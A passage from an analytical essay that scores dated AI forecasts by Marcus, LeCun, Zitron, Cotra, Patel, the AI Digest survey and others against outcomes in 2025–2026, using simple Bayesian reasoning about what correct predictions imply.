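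Ten claims are too few to show much skill. Someone guessing by coin flip would get at least seven right about 17% of the time. The claims are also related. Aschenbrenner's forecasts of cluster size and revenue and Amodei's forecasts of spending all came true because of the same investment boom, so they are weaker evidence of skill than four independent successes.

Another scorer could reasonably change some of these verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post on Aschenbrenner's essays, acknowledges that his claim about AI staying proprietary was still true if it meant only the very best models. The post grades the claim on a broader reading because his policy advice depended on that reading.

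### What one correct prediction is worth

A correct prediction favours one camp only if the other camp thought the event was less likely. Suppose a reader thinks each camp is equally likely to have the better view of AI, and the short camp gives some event an 80% chance while the long camp gives it 60%. If the event happens, the reader's probability that the short camp has the better view rises from 50% to 80/(80 + 60), or about 57%.

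| Result | Short camp | Long camp |
|---|---|---|
| One such event happens | 57% | 43% |
| Five happen, independently | 81% | 19% |
| One fails to happen | 33% | 67% |
| Two happen and one fails | 47% | 53% |

At these odds, a single miss hurts the short-timelines camp more than two successes help it. If both camps give an event an 80% chance, the result favors neither camp.

The camps often agreed about the near future. According to Taylor, Barnett, who had longer timelines than most people at AI labs, wrote in 2025 that he expected AI 2027 to look roughly correct until around 2029. He did not expect American economic growth to pass 15% in any year up to then, or the share of people in the labour force to fall by more than half. A good benchmark score in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether Barnett or Kokotajlo is right.

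### Sceptics who gave dates

Few sceptics made dated predictions on Patel's or Fridman's podcasts, so a fair test has to include what they wrote elsewhere. At the start of 2025, the critic Gary Marcus made 25 forecasts, marking 17 as high confidence, six as medium and two as low (Marcus, *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, 2025). A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence forecasts as correct (Marcus, *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*).

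The most precise of these claims came from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*. Four are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Two require an expert's skill, and four, such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, would challenge the most talented people. Marcus forecast that no single system would do more than four of the ten by the end of 2025.

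Marcus was right. Taylor thought AI could perhaps do the reading task but could not do any four of the tasks on the list. The forecast was fairly safe, though, because Marcus would have been correct even if a system could do everything on the list that an ordinary adult can do.

Some of his other successes were even safer. He forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2025 and that models would continue to make things up. On *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, a Metaculus page of questions about his claims, forecasters gave AGI in 2025 a 4% chance. If Marcus was 99% sure it would not arrive and they were 96% sure, a reader who had trusted both equally should now favor Marcus by only 50.8% to 49.2%. At least one influential person did disagree with him, though. Elon Musk had guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025.

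Marcus did worse on investment. He said with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be" the year valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion that October. He had already admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024.

Marcus's bet with Brundage will be much more informative than his 2025 score. If AI systems can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, and Metaculus forecasters gave him a 14.5% chance. If Brundage loses, a reader who had trusted him and those forecasters equally would lower his share of that trust from 50% to about 10%, a bigger change than five successes produced in the earlier example.

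Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made bolder claims in March 2024 but gave no dates for them. He told Fridman, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that an intelligent system must understand the physical world, remember things, reason and plan, and that language models could do these things only in a very primitive way, if at all. They "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan", he said, because they produce one word after another without first working out an answer.

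He also argued that text contains too little information. A large model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 20 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, around 50 times as much. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may teach more than a byte of video.

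LeCun gave no deadline, so his remarks cannot be scored, but the one about reasoning is less plausible now than when he made it. OpenAI released o1 six months later, and several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2026. Like Chollet, LeCun could reply that models trained to reason at length are not the kind he meant. Later evidence gives more support to his doubts about memory and planning. GPT-5 did badly on long-term memory, and the AI managing the San Francisco shop did almost no long-term planning.

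Other sceptics made dated claims that were clearly wrong. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked the forecasts of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry, and found them generally wrong. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also thought Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. Luu had ChatGPT compile the list of predictions, so they may not be typical of Zitron's work. But Luu is not obviously partisan, since his earlier review of futurists was just as harsh on people who expected too much.

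Barnett and Besiroglu, who had longer timelines, also appear to have underestimated AI progress in at least one written bet. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of a set of milestones would occur by January 2026. The milestones included a training run on hardware worth $1 billion and a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A Manifold prediction market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, put their chance of winning at 8%.

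These sceptics were usually right that something dramatic would not happen by a given date. They did much worse when they predicted that an existing trend would stop.

### A survey with the same questions for everyone

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, avoided some of these problems by asking 421 people the same questions about 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

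| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
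| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench. Their median forecast for SWE-bench was only two points below Amodei's prediction of 90%, so his error was typical of people who followed AI closely. But some of them answered after OpenAI announced o3's results, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for that test was well below the final result, and afterwards it was somewhat above it.

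In the survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The group that expected it later was slightly more accurate, averaging 0.059 against −0.014, where individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 39% of the time, so there is no real evidence that either group forecast better.

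This is the best evidence on the question, but it has little bearing on speakers like Erdil. The later group includes people who expected full automation in 2031, and only a tenth of all respondents expected it after 2040.

Forecasters did much worse on AI's effects outside the tests. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", and it did. They also overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of about three and underestimated revenue by nearly half. Many gave ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. For the SWE-bench score, 87% of those ranges contained the right figure, but for revenue only 58% did.

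Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, also underestimated revenue. She predicted about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. At first she thought she had confused annualised December revenue with revenue for the whole year, which was close to $17 billion. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the starting figure supplied with the question, which was out of date because its OpenAI number was from August 2024. The three companies' true total in December 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth rate to that total would have given a prediction of about $24 billion, which is too low by about a fifth instead of almost half.

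She had been a little too optimistic about most of the benchmarks. The usual complaint is that forecasters make the opposite errors, underrating test scores and overrating practical value.

### Why bold claims did worse than the survey

Taylor evaluated 12 notable public claims about 2025 and reached a less favorable conclusion, that most had overestimated AI. She judged one correct, Marcus's claim about the ten tasks, and one partly correct. Nine of the other ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated language models. Among the nine, one person predicted that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but the best score was about 37%.

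The two results are compatible because Taylor collected claims that had attracted attention. She noted that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Suppose 421 people guess a benchmark score and their errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The median guess will be almost exactly right, but the four highest will be about 26 points too high on average. Someone who collected only the highest guesses could wrongly conclude that the whole group expected far too much.

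The claims were also about different things. The AI Digest asked mostly about test scores, which had recent trends to extend. Several of Taylor's claims were about AI replacing workers or solving famous problems, which had no such trends. She was also strict about timing, and marked as false a claim about a model as good as o3 that could run on modest hardware, although DeepSeek released one a quarter late.

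Bold forecasts can also be too cautious. Kokotajlo looked back at his 2021 essay in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he said the number was already in the billions. He had also expected AI assistants to arrive that year. But he was wrong to expect a flood of political propaganda that would split the internet into separate camps, and he expected companies to build chip factories much faster than they did. He said he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right. By AI Futures Project's own grading, events moved more slowly than his later scenario predicted.

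### Impressive or useful?

In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wrote that models were becoming impressive at the rate the short camp predicted but useful at the rate the long camp predicted.

Patel argued that a job involves many small tasks that need judgment and knowledge of a particular workplace. He gave the example of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI lab could train a model to do this, but would need to train it again for the next small task and for another laboratory's slides, while a person learns on the job. Patel took the AI companies' revenue, which was tiny compared with what knowledge workers earn, as evidence that models could not yet learn this way.

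Revenue has been the weakest part of Patel's case. It grew almost fivefold in 2025, faster than the median forecaster had expected in a survey full of AI optimists. Epoch AI offered this growth as a possible counterexample to his summary. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $108 billion a year. Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions by 2030. If the two companies' revenue now doubles every ten months, half its recent pace, it will pass $200 billion a year by about May 2027.

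But some members of the long camp expected fast revenue growth, so it does not refute the camp's view. Erdil predicted that OpenAI's revenue would triple in 2025. Taylor also quotes him as saying that if revenue kept growing at its current rate, AI might automate all remote work within ten years, but he gave that only about a 30% chance because he expected growth to slow. People will also pay a lot for a tool that makes a good programmer faster, even if it cannot replace the programmer. Patel had excluded coding from his complaint that AI was not yet providing much value.

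His summary holds up better for whole jobs. In 2026, AI managers ran a café and a shop at a loss, and the best model completed everything asked of it in only about 3% of AA-Briefcase's month-long office projects. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show a similar split. In January she chose one task in each of five areas that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about 20%. She checked them on 13 August for her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026):

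| Area | Task she gave 80% | Status | Task she gave 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
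| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

If her probabilities were right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August it had done two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones, with more than four months left. She estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. It was well ahead in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but only roughly on track in logistics, where the work is messy.

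Her scoring has some weaknesses. Two AI models helped with it, and one initially scored the short film too high. She also chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work. She credited AI only for the mathematics in the mathematics paper, because several people told her that it still could not explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself.

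A model that succeeds only some of the time can be impressive without being very useful. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra reports that, of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected an even wider gap by the end of 2026. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he thought agents would succeed half the time at work that takes a person years or decades, but 90% of the time only at work that takes hours or days.

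In 2025, Besiroglu proposed a test that would avoid part of this problem. He told Patel that he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish any new game from Steam, an online games shop, without having seen the game before or having guides to it in its training data. At the time, Claude was stuck in a cave in Pokémon Red. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and the next month Claude Fable finished a remake in about 50 hours.

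That is a big improvement, but it does not meet Besiroglu's condition, because the internet is full of advice about Pokémon. Slay the Spire 2, a card game released in 2026, comes closer. Agents using software built specially for it won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher.
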